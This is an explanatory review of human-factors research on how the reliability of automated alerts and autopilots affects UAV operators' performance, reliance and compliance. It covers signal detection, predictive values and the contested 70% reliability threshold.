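# Perfect and imperfect automation in the supervisory control of UAVs: effects on operator performance and reliance

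## The UAV supervisor's task and the ways an aid can be wrong

An unmanned aerial vehicle (UAV) is an aircraft with no pilot on board, but someone on the ground is still responsible for it. As UAVs have come to fly themselves for longer stretches, that person's work has moved from steering towards *supervisory control*, which means setting goals for automated vehicles, watching them, and stepping in when needed. Operators now do much of the watching with the help of an *aid*, meaning automation that detects, alerts, recommends or acts for them. Some aids sound a tone when an engine reading leaves its normal range, others draw a box around a shape in the video that may be a tank, and more advanced ones propose a new route.

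To find out how an aid's mistakes affect the people who use it, researchers seat volunteers at simulated control stations and vary how reliable the aid is. Under *perfect automation* the aid makes no errors during the experiment, though the operators may not know that, and under *imperfect automation* it makes some. The researchers measure how fast and how accurately people respond, how well they keep up their other work and, in some studies, where they look. An operator who relies too much on a fallible aid will miss whatever it misses, while one who stops relying on it loses its help but still has to deal with its interruptions.

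### What the supervisor does

In *Workload Demands of Remotely Piloted Vehicle Supervision and Control*, Wickens and Dixon (2002) modelled their simulator on the work of US Army pilots who flew the Hunter and Shadow aircraft. Eighteen student pilots each flew three missions alone, using four windows on one 19-inch screen.

Each mission had ten legs. At the start of each leg, a message box showed the coordinates of the next target and a question about it for 15 seconds. In the basic version of the task, the pilot turned the aircraft by twisting a joystick and checked the heading against a map. On arrival, the pilot put the aircraft into a holding pattern, zoomed the camera in and answered the question aloud, for example by saying how many tanks there were and on which side of the building. Along the way, the pilot also searched the video for camouflaged bunkers, which were so small on the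 screen that people could generally spot them only by looking straight at them. Meanwhile, the pilot had to monitor four gauges that drifted up and down in the corner of the screen. Eight times in a mission, one of them entered a red zone, and the pilot had about 30 seconds to notice before it reset itself.

The pilot's tasks are hard to do together because sharp vision covers only a small patch of a screen at a time, so a pilot who is reading the gauges is not searching the terrain. One lap of the holding pattern took two and a half to three minutes, long enough for a gauge to fail and recover while the pilot was counting tanks. Wickens and Dixon tried spoken instructions with audible failure alarms in one mission and automatic navigation in another. Both raised the share of gauge failures that pilots caught overall, but neither made a statistically reliable difference once the pilot had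 started circling and inspecting a target. This may be partly because pilots already caught more than 86% of failures in every phase of flight, which left little room for improvement, but the audible alarm did not speed up their responses during inspections either. Wickens and Dixon suspected a "cognitive lockout", in which the pilot either did not register the alarm or chose to put off dealing with it.

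All of this was for a single aircraft, to which the Army at the time assigned two pilots. It wanted one pilot to manage two or more, at least quadrupling the number of aircraft per person. Nobody can continuously steer several aircraft at once, so machines have to keep each one steady and on its route while the person handles the mission and the camera. In *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, a review for the US Army, Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010) found that the number of vehicles one person can supervise falls as the manual work per vehicle rises. In one experiment they cite, operators could handle up to 16 missiles in flight before their performance dropped. Other studies found a lower limit for UAVs.

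The operator still plans the task, instructs the machine, monitors it, intervenes if necessary, and learns from the outcome, a cycle that Chen and colleagues take from the engineer Thomas Sheridan. The *level of automation* determines how much of each step the operator does. It describes how much of a decision the machine makes, from offering information to acting unless the operator stops it.

Automatic flight does not reduce the amount of monitoring. With three aircraft like the one in the simulator, one operator would have to monitor three video feeds and twelve gauges. A second layer of automation therefore provides aids that monitor the feeds and gauges for the operator. For onboard faults, the usual aid is an alert. For targets, an aid may give a *presence alert*, which signals that a target is somewhere in view without giving its position, or a *location cue*, such as a box or an arrow,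 which shows where the suspected target is.

### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

A detecting aid can fail to signal an event or target that is there (a *miss*) or signal one that is not (a *false alarm*). Someone has to choose how readily the aid signals, and for a given detector, a setting that reduces misses increases false alarms.

An aid that searches video for vehicles gives each image a score, which is higher the more the image resembles a vehicle. The aid alerts if the score is above a threshold and stays silent if it is below. Real vehicles score higher on average, but a tank under netting may score lower than an oddly shaped barn. As long as the scores for vehicles and other objects overlap, no threshold will separate them cleanly. If the threshold is low enough to detect the netted tank, the aid will also alert to the barn, and raising it enough to exclude the barn means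 missing the tank too.

Signal detection theory, which deals with such choices, distinguishes a detector's *sensitivity* from its threshold. Sensitivity is how well the scores separate targets from everything else, and only better sensors, data or algorithms will improve it. Where the scores still overlap, the threshold determines the mix of misses and false alarms. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007), used two settings of an aid that warned pilots of conflicts with other air traffic. At the neutral setting, the aid missed 10 of 46 real conflicts and gave false alarms on 10 of 34 harmless passes. At the lower threshold, it missed 4 conflicts and gave 16 false alarms. It got 60 of the 80 cases right at both settings.

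Designers usually choose the lower threshold, and a little algebra shows why. Let *p* be the chance, given the score, that a fault is real. Let *M* be the cost of missing a real fault and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Silence then costs *p* × *M* on average, and an alert costs (1 − *p*) × *F*. The alert is the cheaper choice whenever

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If missing an engine fault is twenty times as bad as a needless look at a gauge, the aid should alert whenever the chance of a fault is above 1 in 21. Alerts just above that threshold will be false about 20 times out of 21, even though the designer has set it correctly for those stakes. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (2019) calls this the fail-safe approach and attributes the large number of false alarms in almost all safety-related workplaces to it. According to *Employing Eye Trackers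 to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* (2025), alarms across many fields still produce too many false positives because their designers want to avoid misses.

The weak point in the calculation is *F*, which is easy to underestimate. A false alarm wastes a few seconds of attention, but a person who has met many of them may also answer the next alert late or not at all, and *F* should include that effect. Wickens and Colcombe remark that designers do not always realise this. They also describe a limit on sensitivity that changing the threshold cannot remove. The further ahead an aid tries to predict trouble, the less certain its data are, so earlier warnings tend to be less accurate.

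### What "95% reliable" leaves out

*Reliability* is the share of cases an aid gets right, so it depends on what counts as a case. The following example is invented, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

A UAV's camera takes 1,000 images, 10 of which contain a target, and an aid checks each image. The aid detects 90% of targets and wrongly flags 5% of the images that have none, so it finds 9 of the 10 targets and raises about 50 false alarms on the other 990 images.

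| | Target present | No target | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid alerts | 9 | about 50 | about 59 |
| Aid stays silent | 1 | about 940 | about 941 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The aid is right in about 949 of 1,000 checks, so "95% reliable" is a fair description. But only 9 of its roughly 59 alerts are true, about 15%, whereas it is right in 940 of the 941 checks where it gives no alert.

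An operator never meets the average of those two situations. At any moment the aid is either signalling or silent, and the useful question is how far to believe it in that state. Statisticians have a name for each answer. The *positive predictive value* is the probability that a target is present given an alert, and the *negative predictive value* is the probability that there is none given silence. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012), point out that Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, yields both from the detector's hit rate, its false alarm rate and the *base rate*, which is how common targets are to begin with. For the alerts in the example:

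positive predictive value = (0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.15.

The alerts are so often false here mainly because targets are rare. If half the images held a target and the detector stayed the same, it would find 450 of 500 targets and raise 25 false alarms. Its alerts would be far more believable, with about 95% of them true, even though its overall reliability would fall from 95% to 92.5%. Overall reliability can also be high when an aid is useless. In the original 1,000 images, an aid that never raised an alert would find no targets and still be right 99% of the time.

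Outside the laboratory, the events an aid must detect are usually rare. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, observe that warnings often have a low positive predictive value even when the detector is very sensitive and its threshold very strict. Wickens and Colcombe report that well over half of the conflict alarms in some air traffic control systems may be false. Experimenters often make events much more common because they need enough of them to measure in an hour or two. In Wickens and Colcombe's own experiments, more than half of the passing aircraft were on a conflict course. An accuracy figure from such a study does not necessarily apply to a mission where only one image in a hundred contains a target.

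Even with the base rate fixed, two aids with the same reliability can err in quite different ways. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, gave two groups of students aids that were each right on 48 of 80 trials, or 60%. One aid caught all 40 failures of a simulated system but added 32 false alarms, so its silence was always correct and its alerts were correct 40 times in 72. The other missed 32 of the 40 failures but never gave a false alarm, so its alerts were always correct and its silence was correct 40 times in 72. It makes sense to rely on the first aid's silence and check its alerts, and to do roughly the opposite with the second. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, set up a similar pair of 60% aids for a simulated UAV and tracked where the pilots looked.

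The psychologist Joachim Meyer introduced the terms for this difference. He raised it as a possibility in a 2001 experiment with students, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, and developed it three years later in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. *Compliance* is responding promptly when the aid signals. *Reliance*, in the narrow sense, is trusting the aid when it is silent and not checking. As Wiczorek and colleagues summarise Meyer's analysis, compliance should depend only on the positive predictive value, and reliance only on the negative predictive value. Experiments have given mixed results on whether real operators keep the two apart.

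How an operator should use the aid also depends on the consequences of a false alert or a missed target. A 15% chance of a target is a poor reason to fire a missile but an excellent reason to look again. In the invented example, the operator finds nine of the ten targets by inspecting the 59 flagged images, but would have to search the other 941 to find the tenth. If a look takes a few seconds and a missed target does little harm, the right policy is to check every alert before acting on it and leave the unflagged images alone. If the tenth target is a missile launcher, some of that searching may be worthwhile. Knowing that the aid is "95% reliable" is not enough to choose between these policies. A supplier could accurately report its reliability as 95% (of images), 90% (of targets) or 15% (of alerts), so any reliability figure needs its definition beside it.

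### Trust, dependence and performance

Researchers often use the word "trust" for things that are better kept apart. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define it as an attitude, roughly the expectation that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose by it. The general word for the person's behaviour is *dependence*, which means how far an operator lets the aid replace their own checking or judgement. Lee and See, like many researchers, call all of this behaviour "reliance". In their account, beliefs about the aid shape trust, trust shapes an intention, and the operator acts on that intention only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an aid but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves.

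Operators' attitudes toward an aid can differ widely from their behaviour. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants knew that a target detection aid was better than they were, yet 84% of them tended to underuse it. They attribute such choices to a wish to stay in control of the decision. Conversely, a busy operator may accept an aid's output without believing in it much, because there is no time to check it. The pilots who were slow to answer an audible alarm while inspecting a target were also busy, and need not have doubted the alarm.

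*Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) separates the attitude of trust and the act of trusting from performance, which also depends on how accurate the machine is. An operator who accepts every recommendation without reading it will score perfectly as long as the aid is perfect. The score doesn't show what that operator would do if the aid failed, which is a standing difficulty with experiments on perfect automation.

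Judging whether an operator depends too much on an aid requires a standard. Chen and colleagues quote a simple one, that operators should step in only when their own decision is more likely to be correct than the aid's. This comparison should use the aid's probability of being correct in the case at hand (15% or 99.9% in the invented example, depending on whether the aid has signalled). People generally overestimate their own probability of being correct. *Over-reliance* means depending on an aid more than its error rate and the time and effort of checking warrant. Parasuraman and Riley, whose 1997 review of how people use automation established much of the terminology, called this misuse, and called the neglect of a useful aid disuse. They traced disuse largely to false alarms, which often arise because whoever set the threshold did not consider the base rate.

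Misuse, on their account, can show up as poor monitoring or as skewed decisions, and later work gives these separate names. *Complacency* is checking an automated system less often than is appropriate. *Automation bias* is following an aid's wrong advice, or failing to act because it gave none. Lee and See recall the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned and whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Most people would call that complacency. The operator who misses the tenth target in the invented example is harder to judge, because 940 of the 941 images the aid did not flag were empty, and a sensible person might have skipped them all. Missing a failure is not enough to show that an operator was complacent without an independent standard for how often they should have checked.

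## What a perfect aid gains, and how unreliable an aid can be before it stops helping

An aid that never errs shows the most help an operator could get. Wickens, Dixon and Chang (2003) measured this in *Using Interference Models to Predict Performance in a Multiple-Task UAV Environment* at the University of Illinois by adding a second aircraft to the simulator from Wickens and Dixon's earlier experiment.

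### One pilot with two aircraft

Thirty-six student pilots took part, all with at least a private licence. The number is 24 in the technical report's abstract, perhaps because each comparison of an aid with no aid involved 24 pilots, but 36 in the methods section and the statistics. Dixon, Wickens and Chang published the same experiment as a journal article in 2005, also with 36 pilots, so the report and the article are one piece of evidence.

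Each pilot flew one mission with a single UAV and another with two. The second UAV had its own monitor, joystick and keypad, and so its own map, camera picture and four gauges. Twelve pilots had no help. Another twelve heard their instructions read aloud and an alarm when a gauge entered the red zone. The last twelve typed in the coordinates of the next target at the start of each leg, and an autopilot flew the aircraft there in a straight line. Both aids worked essentially without error. The best two pilots in every group of six won $10 and $5.

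| | No aid | Spoken instructions and alarms | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bunkers found, one UAV | 57% | 45% | 92% |
| Bunkers found, two UAVs | 40% | 28% | 79% |
| Gauge failures caught, one UAV | 85% | 92% | 93% |
| Gauge failures caught, two UAVs | 73% | 98% | 83% |
| Time to notice a failure, one UAV | 7.2 s | 3.6 s | 8.3 s |
| Time to notice a failure, two UAVs | 10.9 s | 3.9 s | 11.2 s |

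The pilots gave priority to their main job. They answered questions about the named targets about as accurately with two aircraft as with one, and those who steered by hand steered no worse. But with the second aircraft, they did worse at searching for camouflaged bunkers and monitoring the gauges.

Pilots found far more bunkers with the autopilot, whether they controlled one aircraft or two. With two aircraft, they found a larger share (79%) than unaided pilots found with one (57%). Adding the second aircraft lowered the share found by 13 percentage points with the autopilot and 17 without it, but the difference between these drops was not statistically reliable.

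Some of this gain came from straighter flying. Unaided pilots strayed from the route, so only 73% of the bunkers came into the camera's view with one aircraft, and 68% with two. They found 76% and 52% of the bunkers that came into view. The autopilot brought every bunker into view, so its users would have found about 76% and 52% of all bunkers if they had searched no better than the unaided pilots. They actually found 92% and 79%. By this rough estimate, better searching accounts for a little under half of the autopilot's benefit with one aircraft and about two thirds with two. Among bunkers that came into view, adding the second aircraft reduced the share found by 24 percentage points for unaided pilots and 13 for autopilot users, so by that measure the autopilot made the drop nearly half as large.

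The clearest statistical evidence that the autopilot made a second aircraft easier to handle comes from how often pilots asked to see or hear their instructions again. They asked much more often with two aircraft than with one, but the increase was smaller with the autopilot because they no longer had to look up the coordinates in the middle of a leg.

The alarm did not help the bunker search, but it nearly eliminated the extra time pilots took to notice a gauge failure when they had two aircraft instead of one. That extra time was almost four seconds for unaided pilots and a third of a second for pilots with the alarm. Autopilot users were as slow as unaided pilots. They detected a higher percentage of failures, but the difference was well within what chance could produce, although Wickens and colleagues credit the autopilot with improving detection in their discussion. Their tests on response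 times also treat each of about 300 failures as a separate observation, although the responses came from only 36 pilots. The alarm's effect is so large that this hardly matters, but the smaller differences in response time are less certain than the published significance levels suggest.

Wickens and colleagues concluded that one pilot could control two aircraft, but they qualified this heavily because pilots found fewer bunkers with two aircraft than with one, even when their aids were close to perfect.

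### Why an alarm and an autopilot free different resources

An alarm changes how information reaches the pilot, while an autopilot takes over a whole task. Wickens and colleagues partly explain the different results with *multiple resource theory*. It holds that people have partly separate capacities for seeing and hearing, and for perceiving and acting, and that two tasks interfere most when they draw on the same capacity. For example, a driver can follow the news on the radio but not in a newspaper, because reading and driving both require seeing.

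A pilot with an alarm can keep looking at the terrain until it sounds, but Wickens and colleagues think glances at the gauges were already so short that removing them helped the search little. Manual steering is more demanding because the pilot has to read the map, remember the coordinates and turn the joystick. Wickens and colleagues rated each task's demands on perception, thought and response from 0 to 2. Manual steering scored one point on each, and with the autopilot only half a point for perception remained. The alarm reduced the perceptual demand of watching the gauges by half a point and left that task's other demands unchanged.

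The autopilot freed some of the pilots' capacity, but they did not notice failures sooner, presumably because a needle drifting into a red zone makes no sound. Pilots still have to look at the right gauge, which may be on a monitor more than 30 degrees away when they control two aircraft.

The ratings offer a rough check on this account. Wickens and colleagues added them up for each of the six combinations of aid and number of aircraft, and used the totals to predict performance. The predictions correlated at 0.93 with the share of bunkers found but only at 0.18 with the time taken to notice failures. There are only six data points, but the contrast fits the theory, since the total amount of work seems to govern the search, whereas noticing a failure depends mostly on whether the operator must see or hear the signal.

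When both aircraft needed attention at once, unaided pilots took longer over the two tasks than they would have taken doing one after the other, apparently because they lost time switching between them. Pilots with the alarm could deal with a gauge failure on one aircraft and a target on the other in less than the sum of the two times. There were too few of these cases for a statistical test.

The alarm also worked while pilots were inspecting targets, which it had not done in Wickens and Dixon's experiment with one aircraft. Wickens and colleagues attribute the difference to the prize money. They reason that if a few dollars were enough to end the "cognitive lockout", the earlier pilots could have responded to the alarm but chose to put it off. But the prizes did not vary within either experiment, and only the later one timed noticing a failure separately from correcting it, so the comparison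 is suggestive at most.

### The 70% threshold

Wickens and colleagues expected controlling two aircraft to become much harder once the aids made mistakes. In *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation* (2007), Wickens and Dixon pooled 35 comparisons from 16 studies of aids that detect or diagnose to estimate how many mistakes an aid can make before it is worse than no aid.

Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated Wickens and Dixon's review for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and describe how the original worked. Wickens and Dixon left out perfect aids. They included a study if it compared people working alone with people using an imperfect aid, and if the aid's users could also see the raw information. The study had to give enough detail to work out the aid's reliability, and the users had to know, or have learned in training, that the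 aid could err.

Wickens and Dixon scored a comparison +1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if they did significantly worse, and 0 if there was no significant difference. A few comparisons scored +2 or −2 because the study had tested several aids and one was significantly better or worse than another that already differed from no aid. They then fitted a straight line to the scores against reliability. The line rose with reliability and crossed zero at 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%. Below that point, an aid was more likely to harm performance than to improve it.

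In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) still describe 70–75% reliability as a critical threshold below which an aid may be worse than no aid.

One weakness lies in the scoring. Statistical significance depends on how many people took part as well as on how much the aid helped, so a small study with a large effect can score 0 while a large study with a trivial effect scores 1. Rein and colleagues replaced the scores with an effect size, Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between average performance with and without the aid, divided by the standard deviation. They also dropped seven of the 16 studies, mostly because these lacked a usable comparison with unaided work, and added three others. Their 34 comparisons gave the line

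*d* = 7.11 × *R* − 4.64,

where *R* is reliability as a fraction. Setting *d* to zero gives *R* = 0.65, which is close to the original 70%. However, reliability accounted for only 24% of the variation in effect size, and for 13% once Rein and colleagues removed two extreme results. They also resampled their data a million times to see how far chance could move the crossing point, and got a 95% interval from 39% to 72%. Even that may be too narrow, because they resampled single comparisons as if they were independent, and many came from the same experiment.

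Nearly all the evidence of harm comes from one research group. Wickens and Dixon had found significant harm in five of their 16 studies, but Rein and colleagues excluded three of the five because they did not directly compare the aid with no aid. The only remaining negative effects were in two studies by Dixon, Wickens and their co-workers. Without those two studies, no crossing point could be calculated.

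Those studies matter most for a UAV supervisor, though, because their participants monitored a simulated aircraft while doing other tasks. In Dixon and Wickens's 2006 experiment with a simulated UAV, 64% reliable aids lowered performance in all four of the comparisons that Rein and colleagues list, significantly in two. An 80% reliable aid did not improve performance in either of its two comparisons. So the 70% threshold is poorly supported as a general rule, and it may be too low for UAV control.

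### How the count changes the answer

The pooled studies did not all calculate reliability the same way. Calculating the share of cases an aid gets right requires counting the occasions when nothing was wrong and the aid correctly stayed silent. When gauges drift continuously, experimenters cannot count these occasions, so some leave them out and divide the hits by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms.

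The 2006 UAV experiment seems to have done this. One of its aids, rated 64% reliable, caught 94% of the failures, and 67% of its alerts were true. For every 100 failures, that makes 94 hits, 6 misses and about 46 false alarms, and 94 out of 146 is 64%. This calculation leaves out the times the aid correctly stayed silent while the gauges were healthy.

A simulated air traffic task from 2003, by Hitchcock and colleagues, lies at the other extreme. One of its aids caught only 40% of the events, and only 40% of its alerts were true, but it was rated 95% reliable because it was usually correct in giving no alert. Excluding those correct non-alerts, it was right in 40 of 160 cases, or 25%. People did significantly better with this aid than without it, whereas the UAV aid worsened performance. On the stricter count, the harmful UAV aid was more than twice as reliable as the helpful air traffic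 aid, yet the regression puts their published figures on a single scale.

Rein and colleagues had the same problem with the system they were evaluating, the FAA's Conflict Probe, which warns air traffic controllers when two aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other. In a test on recorded traffic from the Washington control centre, containing about 17,000 encounters between aircraft, its best reliability was 96% if every encounter it rightly ignored counted in its favour and 19% if none did. Many of those encounters were between aircraft up to 25 nautical miles apart, which would not have worried a controller. Because one figure is far above the threshold and the other far below it, the FAA could not use the threshold to decide whether to show the warnings on controllers' radar displays.

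Combining misses and false alarms into one reliability figure also obscures their different effects. Dixon and colleagues tested two aids on students, both 60% reliable. By Rein and colleagues' calculation, the aid that gave false alarms lowered performance by more than two standard deviations on both measures. The aid that missed failures lowered it by about one standard deviation on the first measure and, if anything, raised it slightly on the second. In an eye-tracking study of 60%-reliable alerts, Wickens and colleagues also found that misses and false alarms disturbed pilots' attention in different ways.

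One would expect this if people judge an aid's alerts and its silence separately. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, pooled earlier experiments and found that people more often followed alerts without checking when more of the alerts were true. They accepted silence more readily when it was more often correct, and they checked the raw information more as the aid got worse.

In Rein and colleagues' data, separate figures for the two kinds of error did not predict performance better than overall reliability did. Hit rate and positive predictive value had no reliable relationship with the benefit of an aid. A higher false alarm rate seemed to go with a smaller benefit, but the trend reversed when Rein and colleagues removed four extreme results. A dozen studies of very different tasks may be too few to separate the effects of the two kinds of error.

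### Task difficulty and the operator's own ability

How much an aid can help depends on how well the operator would do alone. The largest gains in the pooled studies came from artificial search tasks, and Rein and colleagues suspect that novices benefit from imperfect aids partly because they start from a low level. In one search task, an aid that was 67% reliable, slightly below the level thought necessary to help, improved performance by about three standard deviations. Experienced air traffic controllers already perform well, and Rein and colleagues suggest that interruptions from an aid that is 80% or even 90% reliable could worsen their performance.

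Workload also changes the comparison. The unaided Illinois pilots caught 85% of gauge failures with one aircraft and 73% with two, so an alarm could improve their performance more when they had two. But an operator with two aircraft also has less time to check whether an alarm is true, so it is unclear whether a heavier workload makes a mediocre aid more useful or more harmful.

Researchers disagree about how task difficulty affects the benefit of an aid. Zhang and colleagues cite one study in which aids helped with difficult tasks, another in which problem-solving got worse, and a third in which difficulty made no difference. They varied both difficulty and reliability, though in a laboratory task very different from UAV control. Thirty-six students sorted shapes into circles and ellipses. Easy shapes were clearly one or the other, and difficult ones lay in between. In separate sessions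 of 400 trials, the students worked alone, with an aid that was right 82% of the time, and with an aid that was right 50% of the time, no better than chance. The aid's suggestion appeared above the shape, and the students got feedback after every trial.

The coin-toss aid slowed the students down compared with working alone, even though they could ignore it. The better aid did not make them reliably faster. They took about 15 milliseconds longer with it than without it on easy shapes, and there was almost no difference on difficult shapes. Neither result was distinguishable from zero, although the contrast between easy and difficult shapes was statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues also compared the whole distribution of response times with and without help, and found that even correct suggestions generally did not change the students' efficiency. They still conclude that aids helped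 in the difficult task.

The researchers excluded four students who were wrong more than half the time when the better aid misled them on difficult shapes, reasoning that these students were not really doing the task. But anyone who simply follows an aid will be wrong every time it is wrong, so the exclusions may have affected the results by removing the people who depended on the aid most.

In a second experiment, aids of different reliability were randomly intermixed. Performance then depended less on an aid's overall reliability and more on whether each suggestion was correct. Zhang and colleagues think that people need a run of experience with one aid before its reliability affects how they use it. If so, a threshold from experiments in which each person used one aid for an hour may not apply to an operator who switches between several.

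### Why people do worse with an aid they could ignore

In all the studies behind the 70% figure, the operators could see the raw information for themselves. Anyone with a poor aid could have disregarded it and, interruptions aside, done as well as before. In theory they should even have gained a little. Suppose that a person and an aid make independent errors, and that the person combines all the evidence from both in the best possible way. Their joint sensitivity is then

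*d′*(team) = √(*d′*(person)² + *d′*(aid)²).

Here *d′* (different from Cohen's *d*) is the distance between a detector's average scores for targets and for everything else, in standard deviations. If half of the cases are targets and the threshold is neutral, a person who is right 75% of the time has a *d′* of about 1.35, and an aid that is right 60% of the time has a *d′* of about 0.5. Together they could reach about 1.44, or 76% correct. The gain is tiny, but under the formula an aid does not make performance worse at any reliability.

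The harm must therefore come from the way people use the aid, or from the attention it takes up. According to Wickens and Colcombe, people depend on an aid less as it gets worse, but below a reliability of about 75% they may still depend on it when they would do better to ignore it.

With good aids, people make the opposite mistake and rely on the aid too little. In the experiment in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants had an aid with a *d′* of 3, which means it was right about 93% of the time under the same assumptions. The aid also estimated how certain each judgement was. Even so, the participants' results came close to those predicted by the least efficient ways of combining two opinions, and pairs of people worked together much more efficiently than a person and an aid did. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) gives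 a possible explanation from earlier research, that people lean towards the aid's answer in each case, but not far enough.

If people's dependence on their aids changed less than the aids' quality, they would depend too much on a poor aid and too little on a good one. Their habits would then partly determine the break-even point. An operator who quickly learned to disregard a bad detector would lose only the time its interruptions took.

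## How false alarms and misses change the response to alerts

How people use an aid depends partly on which errors they expect from it. For example, a pilot may search the terrain while an automated aid monitors the UAV's gauges. If the aid tends to miss faults, the pilot has to keep checking the gauges even when no alert sounds, and the search suffers. If it tends to give false alarms, the pilot can ignore the gauges until an alert sounds, but then has reason to finish the current task first or to read the gauge carefully before reporting a fault.

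### What Meyer's model predicts

In Meyer's terms, misses should reduce reliance and draw attention away from other tasks, while false alarms should reduce compliance and slow the response to every alert, including true ones. Misses should therefore mainly harm the operator's other work, and false alarms should mainly harm the task that the aid supports.

In its strict form, the model also predicts that false alarms do not change what the operator does when there is no alert, and that misses do not change the response to an alert. Reliance and compliance would then be independent. Dixon and colleagues point out that Meyer implied this without quite stating it, and an ideal operator would arguably behave this way.

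Independence is harder to test than the main predictions. The test needs to compare a perfect aid with one that gives false alarms but never misses a fault. Silence from either aid means there is no fault, so if people check more when the imperfect aid is silent, the false alarms must be the reason. Comparing an aid that gives false alarms with one that misses faults is not enough, because people may rely less on both than they would on a perfect aid.

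### Two experiments with a simulated UAV

Dixon and Wickens (2006), in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, tested the model in two experiments with 32 and 24 participants, some of them licensed pilots. They had much the same tasks as in the earlier Illinois simulator studies, with an audible alert to help them monitor the gauges. The gauges had green and red zones, so participants could tell at a glance whether an alert was true.

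With the less reliable aids, false alarms were associated with poorer performance on the gauges, and misses with poorer performance on the other tasks. Dixon and Wickens concluded that false alarms affect compliance, misses affect reliance, and the two are "relatively independent of each other". They also concluded that an aid must be fairly reliable to help with the operator's work overall.

The evidence that reliance and compliance are independent was weaker than the evidence for the main predictions. Dixon and Wickens revisited these results in a later paper with McCarley and wrote that false alarms had appeared to reduce reliance as well as compliance, though their measures of the other tasks had been too insensitive to establish this. Participants in these early UAV experiments typically met only two or three errors of the kind the aid was prone to, so the failure to find an effect is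 poor evidence that there is none.

Dixon and Wickens also had to infer attention from performance. A pilot who finds fewer targets may be looking at the gauges, or looking at the terrain while thinking about something else.

### Where the pilots looked

Wickens and colleagues repeated part of the work with an eye tracker. Thirty-nine student pilots each flew one practice leg and nine experimental legs with a single UAV. They monitored the gauges and again had to report on named targets and find small camouflaged ones along the way.

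Ten gauge failures occurred during the session, with no more than two in any leg. Each lasted 30 seconds. If the pilot had not reported it by then, the screen flashed bright red and an alarm sounded. Some failures occurred under what Wickens and colleagues call low workload, when the pilot was only steering and searching, and others under high workload, when the pilot was zooming and panning the camera to inspect a target.

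One group of pilots had no aid, and another had an audible alert that never erred. A third group's alert gave three false alarms and missed one failure, while a fourth group's missed three failures and gave one false alarm. The pilots knew whether their alert was perfect and, if not, which kind of error to expect. Wickens and colleagues rate both imperfect alerts as 60% reliable, apparently by counting four errors in ten events and leaving out the time when the alert was correctly silent. Aids seem to stop helping below about 70% reliability, but Wickens and colleagues argue that aids that must predict events, such as conflicts between aircraft, can be this unreliable in practice.

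| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid prone to false alarms | Aid prone to misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **High workload** | | | | |
| Failures detected | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Response time | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Time to first look at gauges* | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |
| **Low workload** | | | | |
| Failures detected | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Response time | 7.2 s | 2.2 s | 3.0 s | 3.4 s |
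| Gaze on gauges | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Gaze on target window | 50.0% | 58.7% | 56.4% | 45.5% |
| Gaze on navigation map | 36.7% | 39.2% | 32.2% | 35.1% |
| Gaze on message box | 4.1% | 6.6% | 9.0% | 11.9% |
| Camouflaged targets detected | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |

*Measured from the failure for pilots with no aid, and from the alert for the others.

All four groups did about equally well at their main job of flying to the named targets and reporting on them. At low workload, they also caught every gauge failure, and pilots with any of the three aids responded faster than those without one. The aids' errors did little harm to fault detection when pilots had time to deal with them.

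Under high workload, false alarms made pilots much worse at detecting failures. Pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid caught only 42% of failures, even though the aid signaled nearly all of them, while pilots with no aid caught 92%. After an alert, pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid took an average of 16 seconds to look at the gauges. Those with the miss-prone aid took 4 seconds, about the same as those with the perfect aid. Both results match the predictions of Meyer's model for compliance.

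The gaze shares fit the prediction for reliance, though less firmly. Pilots with the miss-prone aid looked at the gauges more than three times as much as those with the perfect aid. They also looked least at the terrain in the target window and found the fewest camouflaged targets there.

The aid announced roughly two thirds of the failures, so those pilots had fewer to find for themselves than the unaided pilots did. If they were only making up for the aid's misses, they should have needed less time on the gauges, but they spent more (18.6% of their gaze against 13%). When they were inspecting a target, however, they caught only 58% of failures. They looked at the gauges promptly after an alert, so the aid had probably missed most of the failures they didn't catch. They seem to have checked the gauges too much when they were free to do so and too little when they were busy.

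Attention may not fully explain the results for the perfect aid. The aid cut the gauges' share of gaze by more than half, and the target window's share rose from 50% to 58.7%. But pilots with this aid detected 82% of the camouflaged targets, compared with 89% for pilots without one. This difference may well be chance, since the differences among all four groups were not significant (*p* = 0.10). Still, there is no sign that the extra looking helped. Pilots with an essentially perfect alarm also found fewer bunkers than unaided pilots in the earlier experiment with one and two aircraft.

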